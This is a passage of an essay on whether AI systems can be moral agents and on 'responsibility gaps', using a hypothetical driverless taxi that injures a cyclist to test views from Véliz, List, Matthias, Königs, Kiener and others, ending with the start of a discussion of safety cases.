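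Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), discusses an objection to the view that moral agency requires consciousness. People are good at telling who is a moral agent, yet nobody can inspect anyone else's consciousness, so they can't be using consciousness to tell. One answer is that people do know that other humans are conscious. Another is that a concept can have conditions that are hard to verify. For example, a will is valid only if its author was of sound mind, even when it's too late to find out. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the objection to non-humans, whose consciousness is uncertain. But the objection depends on people's skill at recognising moral agents, and there is no agreed list of non-human moral agents to test that skill against.

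### Acting for reasons

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but experiences nothing. It would give to charity and betray its friends without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent. She thinks algorithms already resemble zombies in some of their functions, such as choosing whom to hire, and argues that they cannot be moral agents either.

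She argues that a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, and that a reason is something that matters to the one who acts on it. Nothing matters to anything that cannot feel, and algorithms cannot feel, so they cannot act for moral reasons. She imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. She says the person's aching arms are only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, since it has no desires and no idea what aching arms are like. At most, its values are items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

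Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people can only programme it. This claim has dated quickly, because people who use assistants built on language models can type in an objection and get a different recommendation, often with a rationale. Véliz could reply that the objection is just another input and that the assistant still doesn't care about the outcome. Her argument would then depend on whether the machine cares, and its responsiveness to arguments would be irrelevant.

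A person can understand why it is wrong to cause a particular harm without having experienced that harm. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and others would still blame one of them for deliberately breaking a cyclist's arm. But these people do have other feelings, such as fear and disappointment, so neither this example nor any other human case can settle whether a being with no feelings at all could see anything wrong with harm.

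### Choosing otherwise

Porter and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible only if they could have chosen otherwise, and they assume that AI systems never can. They do not make feelings a condition.

Fischer and Ravizza reject the first premise, but that would do little to support the claim that a machine can be answerable. Anyone defending that claim would then have to show that the machine responds to reasons through a mechanism of its own.

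The second premise depends on what counts as choosing. Software that compares several manoeuvres and takes the one with the best score does select something, and it would have selected differently if the scores had been different. Courtenage uses a story about three people to explain why this may not be enough. X wants Z to suffer. In one version, X stands ready to block any plan of Y's that would spare Z, but Y wants to hurt Z anyway and does so. Y can still be responsible. In another version, X tampers with Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of sparing Z. Now Y is not responsible, although Y has as many ways of acting as in the first version. On this view, responsibility depends on where the preference among the options came from.

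Randomness would not make a machine answerable. Floridi and Sanders called machines free partly because they are non-deterministic, but Courtenage compares this with a person who rolls a die to decide whether to do something harmful. That person is responsible because they chose to obey the die, whereas a machine with a random element did not choose to have it.

### Intentions of its own

In *Computer systems*, written before her dispute with Floridi, Deborah Johnson takes five conditions for action from the philosophical tradition. First, the agent has an internal state that includes beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". Second, the agent does something outwardly. Third, the internal state causes that behaviour. Fourth, the behaviour has an effect in the world, and fifth, the effect falls on somebody who can be helped or harmed. Johnson thinks computers meet the last four fairly easily.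 For example, a computer can send a signal that turns off a patient's life support. The taxi also affected the cyclist.

Computers fail the first condition, in her view, because they have no mental states. Even if their internal states counted as mental, they would not include intendings to act, which arise from an agent's freedom. Once people have built and deployed a computer, it behaves from necessity. But human brains may also behave from necessity. Many philosophers think people would still be free in that case, as long as they act on their own reasons, so these philosophers need some other ground for denying that a machine is free.

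Johnson argues that computers, unlike rocks, have intentionality, meaning that they are directed at things in the world, and that they get it from the people who make them. Brey calls this derived intentionality, a term from the philosopher John Searle. A speed bump is for slowing cars because designers and traffic planners wanted cars to slow down, but the bump itself did not intend this. Johnson concludes that designer, artefact and user all contribute to an action and that moral evaluation should cover all three.

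Trained software is a harder case than a speed bump. The developer wanted the taxi to reach its destination without hitting anyone, so that aim derives from people. But nobody at the company intended the software to predict that a particular cyclist would stay near the kerb; that prediction came from training. How far the software's behaviour derives from its designers is therefore a matter of degree. This does not make the prediction an intention of the taxi's, because a speed bump that delays an ambulance also does something nobody intended.

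### What companies suggest about machines

The best-developed case for the other side starts from organisations. In List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an intentional agent is anything with states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it would like the world to be, and the capacity to act on both. Companies and states qualify, List argues, because social scientists cannot explain what they do without treating them as agents. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must meet three further conditions:

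- Moral agency: it can make judgements about what is right and wrong, and respond to them appropriately.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it has the control required for choosing between its options.

A dog fails the first condition. A well-organised company can meet all three, since it has ethics committees and compliance departments that make judgements and can stop a project. It is also what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge it with reasons and expect reasons in return. List thinks a being needs consciousness, or at least the potential for it, to matter for its own sake, but not to be responsible. He concludes that a machine could in principle meet the three conditions, since nothing about electronic hardware rules them out, but he does not claim that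 any existing machine does.

Someone might object that a company's decisions are just its members' decisions. List replies with formal results about voting, some of which he proved with Pettit. Suppose, for example, that the taxi's developer replaces its safety engineer with a panel of three, who vote separately on whether the tests are good enough for cyclists, for pedestrians and for junctions. The company releases an update if a majority votes yes on each question. The first engineer is dissatisfied only with the cyclist tests, the second only with the pedestrian tests and the third only with the junction tests. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the panel judges the update ready and the company releases it, although all three engineers think it isn't ready.

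List also uses Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy throughout, but no individual's legal responsibility was close to proportionate to the disaster. Treating the company itself as responsible would have helped fill that gap. But List argues that the company must still meet the conditions for responsibility, since a hurricane doesn't become responsible just because nobody else is.

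### What the people in a company supply

The obvious objection to List is that a machine has no members. A company can answer because people in it can. When the cyclist writes to the developer, somebody reads her letter, understands that she is hurt and thinks about what to say. List replies in his notes that it doesn't matter how an organisation comes to be conversable, as long as it is conversable as a whole, and that a machine would simply need a different mechanism.

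This keeps the possibility open, but the comparison with companies then supports much less. Companies show that a responsible entity need not itself be conscious, but every company that people have ever blamed was full of conscious people, so the comparison does not show that there can be responsibility where nobody is conscious. Courtenage reports that the philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks responsibility requires a felt awareness that one is about to do wrong, and that companies can be responsible because their members can have it. The boycott is also a weak counterexample, because it works through managers who notice the lost sales and understand what the customers are objecting to.

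The comparison is more helpful if we take List's conditions one at a time. A machine could plausibly have information and the ability to choose between options without any people inside it. It could also produce verdicts about right and wrong. List describes two ways to build a machine that does this, by programming moral constraints into it or by training it on thousands of traffic situations paired with the morally desirable response. Véliz asked whether such verdicts would be judgements, made by something that grasps why they are correct, and the existence of ethics committees doesn't help to answer that question.

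### Can something be responsible if somebody designed it?

Courtenage agrees with List that machines seem at first to qualify in the same way as companies, but argues that their origin disqualifies them. If someone secretly implants beliefs and desires in a person, that person is not responsible for acting on them, even while doing exactly what they want. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control. Courtenage argues that designers do the same to a machine, because they determine what it aims at and how it chooses, and the machine is unaware of it. He concludes that a designed machine is never responsible for what it does.

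Founders give companies their purposes, so the manipulation argument would seem to excuse companies as well. Courtenage thinks it does not, because a company's will is partly made up of its members' wills, which the founders did not design, so the manipulation is only partial. A machine's developers also have free will, but they are not part of the machine. Letting the machine rewrite its own code makes no difference, since it would judge the old code by standards that the old code gave it.

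One weakness in the comparison with manipulation is that a manipulator overrides a will the person already had, while the taxi had no earlier preferences to override. It makes more sense to say that the taxi was never a candidate for responsibility than that it has an excuse. In that case, the conditions given earlier explain why, and the fact that someone designed it adds nothing to the explanation.

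Human beings do not choose their genes or their upbringing either. List, like Floridi, compares a machine's makers to the parents of an adult, who is a separate agent from them. Courtenage allows that a machine could be responsible if its design were weak enough. He imagines a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from the happy people it meets. He doesn't say how weak the design must be, and he admits that he does not know how anyone could verify such claims.

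Gudmunsen's thesis reaches a similar conclusion without requiring consciousness. A moral agent must have intentional states, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous. Artificial agents normally cannot meet the last two conditions together. Gudmunsen thinks that a machine could respond to moral reasons, but that many machines would do so only by deferring to others' moral judgement. Designed systems are generally not autonomous, although a few special kinds of design might make them so. Gudmunsen considers letting artificial agents evolve the most promising route.

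This reflects a dispute over whether responsibility depends on an agent's past. Suppose two taxis run identical software, but a company trained one taxi's software and the other's evolved in a simulation and happened to turn out the same. If responsibility depends only on what an agent can do now, either both taxis are responsible or neither is. If it also depends on how the agent came by its values, the evolved taxi might be responsible and the trained one not. Examining the software could not settle which view is right, because it is the same in both taxis.

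A developer who followed Gudmunsen's or Courtenage's route to a responsible machine would give up some of the control that makes it possible to show that a taxi is safe. Courtenage says that a design has to constrain a machine, or its makers have no assurance that it will do what they want. List sees a related trade-off, since a machine with programmed constraints is easier to check in advance, but a trained one may come closer to human moral judgement.

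### Appearances and assigned roles

Coeckelbergh thinks all these conditions require the impossible. Nobody can look into another person's mind to check for free will, and in ordinary life nobody tries. People hold one another responsible based on how they appear and behave. He proposes treating machines the same way, giving them "virtual" responsibility to the extent that they appear to be moral agents. They would receive only virtual blame. For example, a robot might look unhappy when someone scolded it. In 2009 he thought that no robot came close to appearing to be a moral agent. Until one did, he said, people should blame users and designers, who would have to show that they were not responsible.

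Assistants that apologise and explain themselves now come much closer to appearing like moral agents, which makes the weakness of the proposal easier to see. The taxi's developer could add a loudspeaker and a language model to generate an apology to the cyclist. The taxi would then appear more like a moral agent but be no better at predicting what cyclists do. Investigators have better evidence in the code and the logs, so they have no reason to rely on appearances alone.

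Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) also set consciousness aside in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They focus on AI agents that run for long periods and remember past interactions, and they treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and assign wherever useful. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach. They suggest that something similar might work for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner.

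Leibo and colleagues propose a status that people confer, and they deny that there is any deeper fact for it to match, so List's hurricane doesn't count against their proposal. The status may be worth having, but it is different from answerability, since a ship can be seized to pay for damage even though it can't justify anything. The status also suits the taxi badly, because the cyclist can easily find out who owns and runs the taxi.

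Brey divides his moral factors into positive and negative, and into intentional and accidental. A speed bump is a positive, intentional factor in safe driving, while a pothole that happens to slow cars down is a positive, accidental one. In the collision, the parked van and the taxi's wrong prediction are both negative and accidental, so even these finer categories do not distinguish them. Brey's more useful point is that we can argue with a person, but can only rebuild, move or remove a speed bump. He suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for a future system that could reason about morality and take criticism of its decisions without being open to blame.

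### The taxi against each condition

| Condition | Facts about the taxi | What philosophers dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Nobody has good evidence that driving software feels anything | Whether something that feels nothing could be answerable, or only not open to blame |
| Acting for reasons | It reacts to where the cyclist is, but nobody can put an argument to it | Whether a reason has to matter to whoever acts on it |
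| Moral judgement | It predicts and steers, and makes no judgement about whether overtaking is permissible | Whether the verdicts of a machine trained to give them would be judgements |
| Knowledge | It registered the cyclist and wrongly predicted her path | Whether storing information amounts to knowing |
| Choice | It started to overtake when it could have stayed behind her | Whether selecting an option is choosing it |
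| Its own intentions | Its developer set the aim, and training produced the prediction | Whether what comes out of training still derives from the designers |
| Freedom from its design | A company trained it, and it has not changed since the update | Whether an agent's history matters, and how weak a design would have to be |

For most of these conditions, more facts about the taxi would not settle the dispute. Moral judgement is the exception, because the taxi makes no moral judgements, whether or not a better machine's verdicts would count as such. It therefore fails the first of List's three conditions, even though List is the most willing of these philosophers to hold a machine responsible. He and his opponents disagree about machines that might be built one day, but they can agree that this taxi is not answerable for the broken arm.

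The developer could add a language model that explained each of the car's manoeuvres to the cyclist and replied to her objections. Somebody would still have to check whether the explanation described what had actually caused the manoeuvre or was only a plausible story, and whether her objections could change how the car drove.

The facts in the middle column are still worth establishing. An investigator might find that the sensors detected the cyclist moving out a second before the car reacted, or that the previous version would have braked. Such findings would not make the taxi more answerable, but they would help show whether the engineer's tests should have caught the fault.

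## Does a learning machine leave nobody answerable?

The taxi cannot answer for the cyclist's broken arm. This would matter less if some person or company clearly could, but everyone involved has at least a partial excuse. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn would make such excuses common and valid. He called the result a responsibility gap.

Philosophers still disagree about whether learning machines create "responsibility gaps", where nobody is answerable for a harm. The organisers of *Beyond Responsibility*, an April 2026 workshop at the German university FAU, described both the definition and the existence of these gaps as contested. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

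### The argument from lost control

Matthias starts from the way people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in a manual. The operator accepts responsibility for the results as long as the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The specification can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. People who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this division is fair because it follows control, since operators who know what to expect can decide how to act.

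His argument about learning machines has five steps, some of which he leaves unstated:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. To control a machine, people must be able to predict what it will do and intervene when it goes wrong.
3. When a machine learns, its makers and operators lose much of this ability.
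4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. For some of the resulting harms, somebody ought to be responsible.

Matthias argues at length only that people lose control over learning machines. He says little about whether a machine could be responsible, and mostly assumes that somebody should be. By "responsible" he means either that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others can properly resent, censure or praise her. The gap he describes therefore covers both answerability and openness to blame, and a reply that deals with one may not deal with the other.

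In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to decide which ground to avoid. This vehicle also falls into a hole, but the technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars.

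Nobody is responsible in either version, but Matthias calls the loss of the remote-controlled vehicle an accident, not a responsibility gap. Learning alone cannot explain the difference, so a gap must also require some reason to expect that someone is responsible. An injury gives a stronger reason than a lost vehicle. In another example, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched it on, or nobody is responsible.

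### How much control each kind of learning removes

In an ordinary program, the programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct any mistake. Matthias describes how this control gradually shrinks. An expert system, such as one that diagnoses motor faults, draws conclusions from a stored list of rules. Its programmer may not know the order in which the system will apply the rules, but can still read and correct each one.

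A neural network has no such list. Training adjusts the strengths of its many connections until it gives the desired outputs, and nobody can read off what it has learned. People can only give it test inputs and observe what it does.

In Matthias's account, reinforcement learning goes further because the system learns by trial and error while in use. He imagines sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, with a week-long conference on floor 34. The control system should learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, then unlearn this when the conference ends. Test results go out of date as the system changes. Its designer also has to permit errors, because the system learns by trying things out. If it strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can say that nobody could have predicted this.

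In genetic programming, simulated variation and selection produce the program, so its designer never writes the code that will run. A machine that moves about unsupervised may fail where its designer cannot see it, and the designer may learn of the fault too late to intervene.

Matthias's argument is weaker for the taxi than for the lifts because the taxi doesn't learn in use. It drives out of its developer's sight, and nobody can simply read its trained network, but the developer can test exactly the version that will be on the road. The results stay valid for that version as long as the streets resemble the tests.

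Even for the lifts, Matthias's argument depends on a demanding idea of prediction. He admits in a note that people can predict learning machines statistically and might know, for example, that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He replies that this doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors, so it doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But if control required a guarantee, nobody would control an ordinary car either. A company that knowingly sold brakes that failed once in a thousand stops could not excuse itself by saying it didn't know when they would fail.

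Matthias's medical example has the same problem. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which means it raises more false alarms, and a healthy patient receives a frightening diagnosis. Matthias says it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible if everyone clearly knew the program's limits beforehand. That may be true of blame, but the programmer is still answerable, and can give the patient a good justification, having foreseen this kind of error and chosen it over a worse kind.

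Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. In the cyclist's case it is the main point, because people decided to release and deploy the new version, even though nobody decided to hit her.

### Weapons and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots* makes a parallel argument about autonomous weapons. According to Oimann and Tollon's summary in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, such a weapon is too competent for its developers and commanders to be responsible for what it does, but not competent enough to be responsible itself.

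Sparrow also explains why somebody has to be responsible, which Matthias does not. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) discusses two of Sparrow's reasons. One is that if nobody is responsible for war crimes, courts cannot prosecute anyone, and armies will fight more brutally. The other is that respect, which Sparrow thinks an army owes even to its enemies, requires someone to accept responsibility for killing them. Otherwise, he thinks, the army treats them "like vermin". He concludes that armies should not use these weapons. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic, but this is less obvious for taxis than for Mars vehicles, because people can drive taxis.

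In 2016, John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want retribution but nobody deserves it. He worries that people will lose trust in the legal system if it keeps failing to give them a culprit. He also thinks that negligence alone does not deserve retribution, so punishing the safety engineer would not close the gap if he never noticed how limited the cyclist tests were. Königs replies that society should not cater to retributive desires, and that it can punish careless people to deter others. The cyclist understandably wants someone punished, but that is not evidence that anyone deserves it.

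The cyclist may want other things more than someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, which concern blame, explanations to the people affected, explanations to public bodies, and the duty to prevent harm. A court could convict someone at the developer without the cyclist ever learning why the company thought the tests were good enough.

### Careless people are still to blame

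Königs uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which an autonomous system's autonomy leaves nobody open to blame for what it does. He imagines an engineer who builds and sends out an autonomous vehicle by herself. She can't control it once it is on the road or predict its behaviour with any precision, and she makes no effort to identify the risks. It injures several bystanders. She is clearly to blame, although she could not have predicted the particular mistake.

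A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but is blameless when the machine is autonomous. He thinks they have not done so. This is a good challenge because it isolates what autonomy is supposed to contribute. An engineer who properly tests a conventional brake but misses an undetectable crack is also blameless.

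Königs also thinks this removes the fear that gaps will make developers careless, because others can still justly blame careless developers, make them pay compensation or punish them. But blame deters people only if they expect to be found out. It may be hard to show that an engineer overlooked something when their colleagues don't fully understand the network either.

Königs argues, against Sparrow, that an army can spare civilians, keep unintended harm proportionate and use the least harmful means available even if nobody is responsible for what its weapons do, and that it can break all these rules even when someone is responsible. It could show respect by building monuments to the dead or, better, by killing fewer people, which might even require autonomous weapons. He says the same reply covers driverless cars. On this view, the developer would respect cyclists most by hitting fewer of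 them. Reducing injuries matters a great deal, but it does not give an injured cyclist an answer when she asks what happened to her.

Königs would assign blame for her injury according to how carefully people acted. If the engineer saw the gap in the tests and approved the update anyway, he is to blame and may owe her compensation. If his managers had left him no time for proper tests, they are also to blame. If everyone took due care, nobody is to blame, though Königs leaves open whether someone should still have to compensate her.

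### Champagne's rejoinder

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that Königs contradicts himself by allowing that responsibility gaps may exist while denying that they are a problem. Champagne thinks a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. If Matthias had called the gap "the responsibility problem", nobody could have accepted that it existed and denied that it was a problem.

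Königs had anticipated this. He uses "gap" to mean only that no one is responsible, and says that if the word implied that this was bad, he would deny that there were any gaps. Champagne would count that as progress, but the cyclist's situation is the same whichever way the word is used.

Königs asks engineers to foresee and limit harm. Champagne's more substantial objection is that nobody can do this for a truly autonomous machine. Champagne argues that the machine's decisions after its release have no causal link to what its makers did, so there are no grounds for charging them with negligence. On this view, if such a robot spontaneously murdered people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it.

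This goes too far, because releasing a robot is a cause of what it later does, in the sense that the release is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Champagne could reply that a robot's free decision breaks this causal connection, as an adult child's does with the parents. But he says that only strict autonomy, close to free will, creates responsibility gaps, and that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions. The taxi's manoeuvre came from its training and the decision to release it, so this reply doesn't defend Matthias's argument in this case.

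His practical advice does apply to it. He wants people either not to release autonomous robots or to demand answerability from those who do. They have to demand it beforehand, because developers can excuse themselves afterwards. In the cyclist's case, this suggests that the developer should have publicly accepted the consequences of any collision before the taxis started carrying passengers.

### An arrow that misses

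Huzeyfe Demirtas thinks the supposed gap is not new. In an example from his 2023 dissertation, which Champagne quotes, a soldier shoots an arrow into a war zone after taking all reasonable precautions, and somebody dies. Demirtas argues that the soldier is not responsible for the death, and that the same is true if she deploys an AI system just as carefully and it malfunctions. He does not find this troubling, so he rejects the assumption that somebody ought to be responsible.

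Champagne objects that an arrow has no autonomy, so the analogy leaves out the thing in dispute. An AI system can do something unexpected even when it is functioning. He prefers a comparison with the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who can decide to go another way. The hero throws the gun away, and Champagne suggests that people might do the same with autonomous AI.

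The taxi is more like the arrow, since it failed at something its developer had said it could do. It differs from both because the same software runs in every taxi in the fleet. One collision therefore gives the developer evidence about hundreds of cars, whereas the soldier learns little about her next shot from a stray arrow. On Demirtas's view, nobody is answerable for the first broken arm if everybody was careful before the release. That view would not excuse the developer for a second one a week later if it had kept the same version on the road without investigating.

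### Supervisors and many hands

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, disagrees with Matthias that people lose control to the machine. In his view, a driverless car exercises its agency under human supervision, in a collaboration where people set the goals and can stop or change the car. In the cyclist's case, the supervisors are outside the car. The developer can change the software and the taxi firm can keep the fleet in the depot, so both should explain how they were monitoring the taxis and act on what they learn.

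Matthias argued that supervision is often impossible, because a machine may have better information than the person watching it or act too quickly for anyone to intervene. This was true when the taxi pulled out, since the firm heard of the collision only afterwards. But a firm can still supervise its taxis over a period of weeks. If it had already received several reports of taxis passing cyclists too closely, it could have acted on them, and it should answer for having done nothing.

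Several people would usually share this kind of supervision, which raises the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes this problem from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. When the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, a crew member had gone to sleep and left doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had fitted no lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out what each was responsible for and to what extent. The chapter also describes a third situation, in which a man steps in chewing gum and can't find out who dropped it, although whoever did is to blame.

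According to *Uncovering the gap* (2025), the supposed gap is always either the problem of many hands or a question about collective agents. If it is a problem of many hands, the cyclist needs to know who selected the training data, who designed the tests, who set the release date and who approved the update, and each of those people must answer for their own part. If the company is an agent in its own right, as List argues, she can write to the developer and leave it to work out what its staff did.

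The second option would be much easier for her. But the reduction can't cover every case. Königs's engineer works alone, without a company. Suppose she had tested her vehicle as well as anyone could. If there is still something that somebody should answer for, neither the number of contributors nor the nature of companies explains why nobody can.

### Answering for harm without fault

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener rejects the premise that responsibility requires control over the outcome, at least where responsibility means answerability. He argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability.

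Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver fulfilled his obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, but Kiener thinks the parents can still demand an answer from him. The driver must acknowledge his part, explain what he did and assure them that he took care. A short answer may be enough if he was clearly not at fault. He owes them an answer even if they already know all the facts.

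Kiener supports this with Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. For the lorry driver, the next best thing is to answer for the death. If he dismissed it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would add an insult to the harm.

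The weak point is that the driver did act on his reason to take care, so Kiener has to extend Gardner's idea to the difference between what the precautions were for and what happened. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, and offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver owes. Someone could agree that it would be callous for the driver to shrug off the death, but explain this by a duty of compassion instead of answerability. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement.

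Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law because the driver owes an explanation and can still avoid blame by showing that he was careful.

### Too many people to ask

In another of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the tyres' poor grip occur together. Neither person is at fault, but Kiener says both are answerable for the crash. A person is no less answerable because others contributed, since responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. A small contribution may weaken the obligation to answer, but it doesn't remove it.

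In the cyclist's case, the engineers who trained the new version, the testers, the safety engineer, the managers and the taxi firm's staff all had some obligation to guard against collisions, and many of them contributed to this one. On this account, each would have to explain to her, if she asked, what they did and why they thought it was enough. Kiener concludes that AI causes an abundance of responsibility, not a gap.

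His conditions may make too many people answerable. He assumes everyone involved in developing and using an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against its usual risks. The passenger used the taxi and helped cause the collision by booking it, so the passenger seems answerable too. A better condition would tie the obligation to a role that comes with some power over the risk.

The conditions also leave out someone who matters. In a variation, Dan's settings make the car speed up, but a fault in Carol's backup safety system would have done so if they had not. Kiener says only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system did not cause anything. This may be right about the harm that occurred, but anyone who wanted to prevent the next crash would want an explanation from Carol.

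Kiener recognises that an abundance of responsible people is also a problem. The cyclist cannot question hundreds of people, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Gong (2025) offers a way to choose. When nobody seems responsible, Gong would assign responsibility primarily to those who voluntarily did something that left the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit personally from it. This fits the executives who decided to run taxis without drivers and expected to profit, but it fits a salaried tester much less well. The passenger also chose a driverless ride and benefited from it, so Gong's conditions need some limit too.

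### Taking answerability on

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) proposed that people can make themselves answerable for harm by declaring that they are, much as they can give permission by consenting. They can do this before or after the harm. He rejected an earlier proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, in which a military commander must accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons under her command may do.

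One objection is that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. In his later paper, Kiener replies that many people are strictly answerable already. When one of them declares it, others can fairly hold that person answerable, because he or she has agreed to it. Kiener requires the person to be suitably positioned, so the developer could not meet its obligation to the cyclist by sending a junior press officer. The company's head of safety would be a better choice, but would need access to the test records and permission to discuss them in order to give the cyclist the justification she asked for and not just an apology.

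People who believe in responsibility gaps can object that blame is still missing, or that strict answerability is not real moral responsibility. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent. Once people have a fair and workable way of demanding answers, he sees no further need for blame unless the answers reveal a fault. Kiener's account covers one half of what Matthias meant by responsibility, the ability to explain oneself when asked. The other half, openness to blame, still depends on whether anyone was careless, as it does for Königs.

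The cyclist can get much of this without strict answerability. The safety engineer's approval was his own judgement, so Shoemaker and Smith could also say that he must justify it to the cyclist. Kiener adds only that the engineer is answerable for the broken arm as well as for the approval. This addition matters most for people whose own decisions were beyond criticism.

### What engineers could have foreseen

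Oimann and Tollon think the dispute continues an older one. Some philosophers hold that facts about a person, such as how much they controlled and knew, determine whether they are responsible, and that blame is appropriate only if it fits those facts. Others follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that responsibility rests on people's practices of holding one another responsible, including reactions such as resentment. Oimann and Tollon found that writers who believe in responsibility gaps all take the first view, understandably, since it implies that a person who lacked control is not responsible, whatever others demand of them. The second view makes gaps less likely, but its supporters must explain why people could not make small children responsible just by starting to blame them. They usually answer that a reaction also has to be fitting.

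In the taxi case, the dispute is mainly about whether control requires prediction. If the engineers had to be able to predict this manoeuvre beside this van, they lacked control and Matthias is right to excuse them. But they did control the risk if it is enough that they could estimate how often the new version would misjudge a cyclist who pulls out, and could delay its release. The second standard is more plausible because people already apply it to brakes and medicines. Under that standard, the decision to release the software is what someone must answer for.

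Facts about what the engineer could have foreseen can then settle much of the question. The test records might show that the software had failed in similar simulated situations, or that a colleague had warned the engineer about cyclists and parked vehicles. Either finding would make the release much harder to excuse, and would probably close the supposed gap. Investigators can establish such facts without explaining the whole network.

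If the records show instead that the tests were thorough and nobody could reasonably have found the fault, more facts about the engineers will not settle whether they should answer for the injury. Demirtas would call it bad luck, and Kiener would still want the engineers to answer for it. Whether this is a gap on Da Silva's definition depends on robust intuitions, and people may not share intuitions about a careful company whose machine breaks someone's arm. They would still have to decide how many injuries of this kind a careful company may risk causing, and it is better to decide that before the release.

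## How a safety case assigns responsibility before any harm

Assurance engineers, who specialise in justifying confidence that a system is safe, think a company that runs driverless taxis should answer for their software before anyone is hurt. It should state how safe it believes the taxis are, give its reasons, and let somebody outside the design team check them for mistakes. If a taxi then injures a cyclist, nobody has to reconstruct from memory why the company thought the software was good enough to release.

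In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that platform operators be required to submit safety cases to the regulator, and British law soon required them. Until then operators had worked mainly to detailed rules, so an operator who followed them could say it had done its job even if there was a hazard the rules didn't cover. The new system made operators responsible for finding the hazards. The same approach suits driving software, since no regulator could write a rule for every way a cyclist might move.

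The developer takes on a role responsibility, the duty to have good grounds for its claim of safety. It does not have to predict every manoeuvre. It can claim that unpredicted errors will be rare and that the car will usually recover from them, but it then has to defend that claim. A company that said beforehand that it knew enough has a weak case for the excuse Matthias thought manufacturers could use, that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do.

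### A safety case for the cyclist

A safety case has a main claim, which the developer breaks down into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. Evidence includes test results, analyses and operating records. The argument explains why the evidence is enough, so passed tests alone do not make a safety case. The assumptions are what the argument relies on without proof. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, proposed that a safety case for low-speed automated vehicles should cover the vehicles and their operation, hazard analysis, testing and safety management, and should include a structured explanation of why these together support the claim.

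The taxi's developer might have written something like this about cyclists, with all the figures invented. The main claim is that, within its domain, the new version is acceptably unlikely to injure a cyclist who pulls out to pass an obstacle. The acceptance criterion is fewer than one such injury in 10 million miles. Four smaller claims support the main one:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
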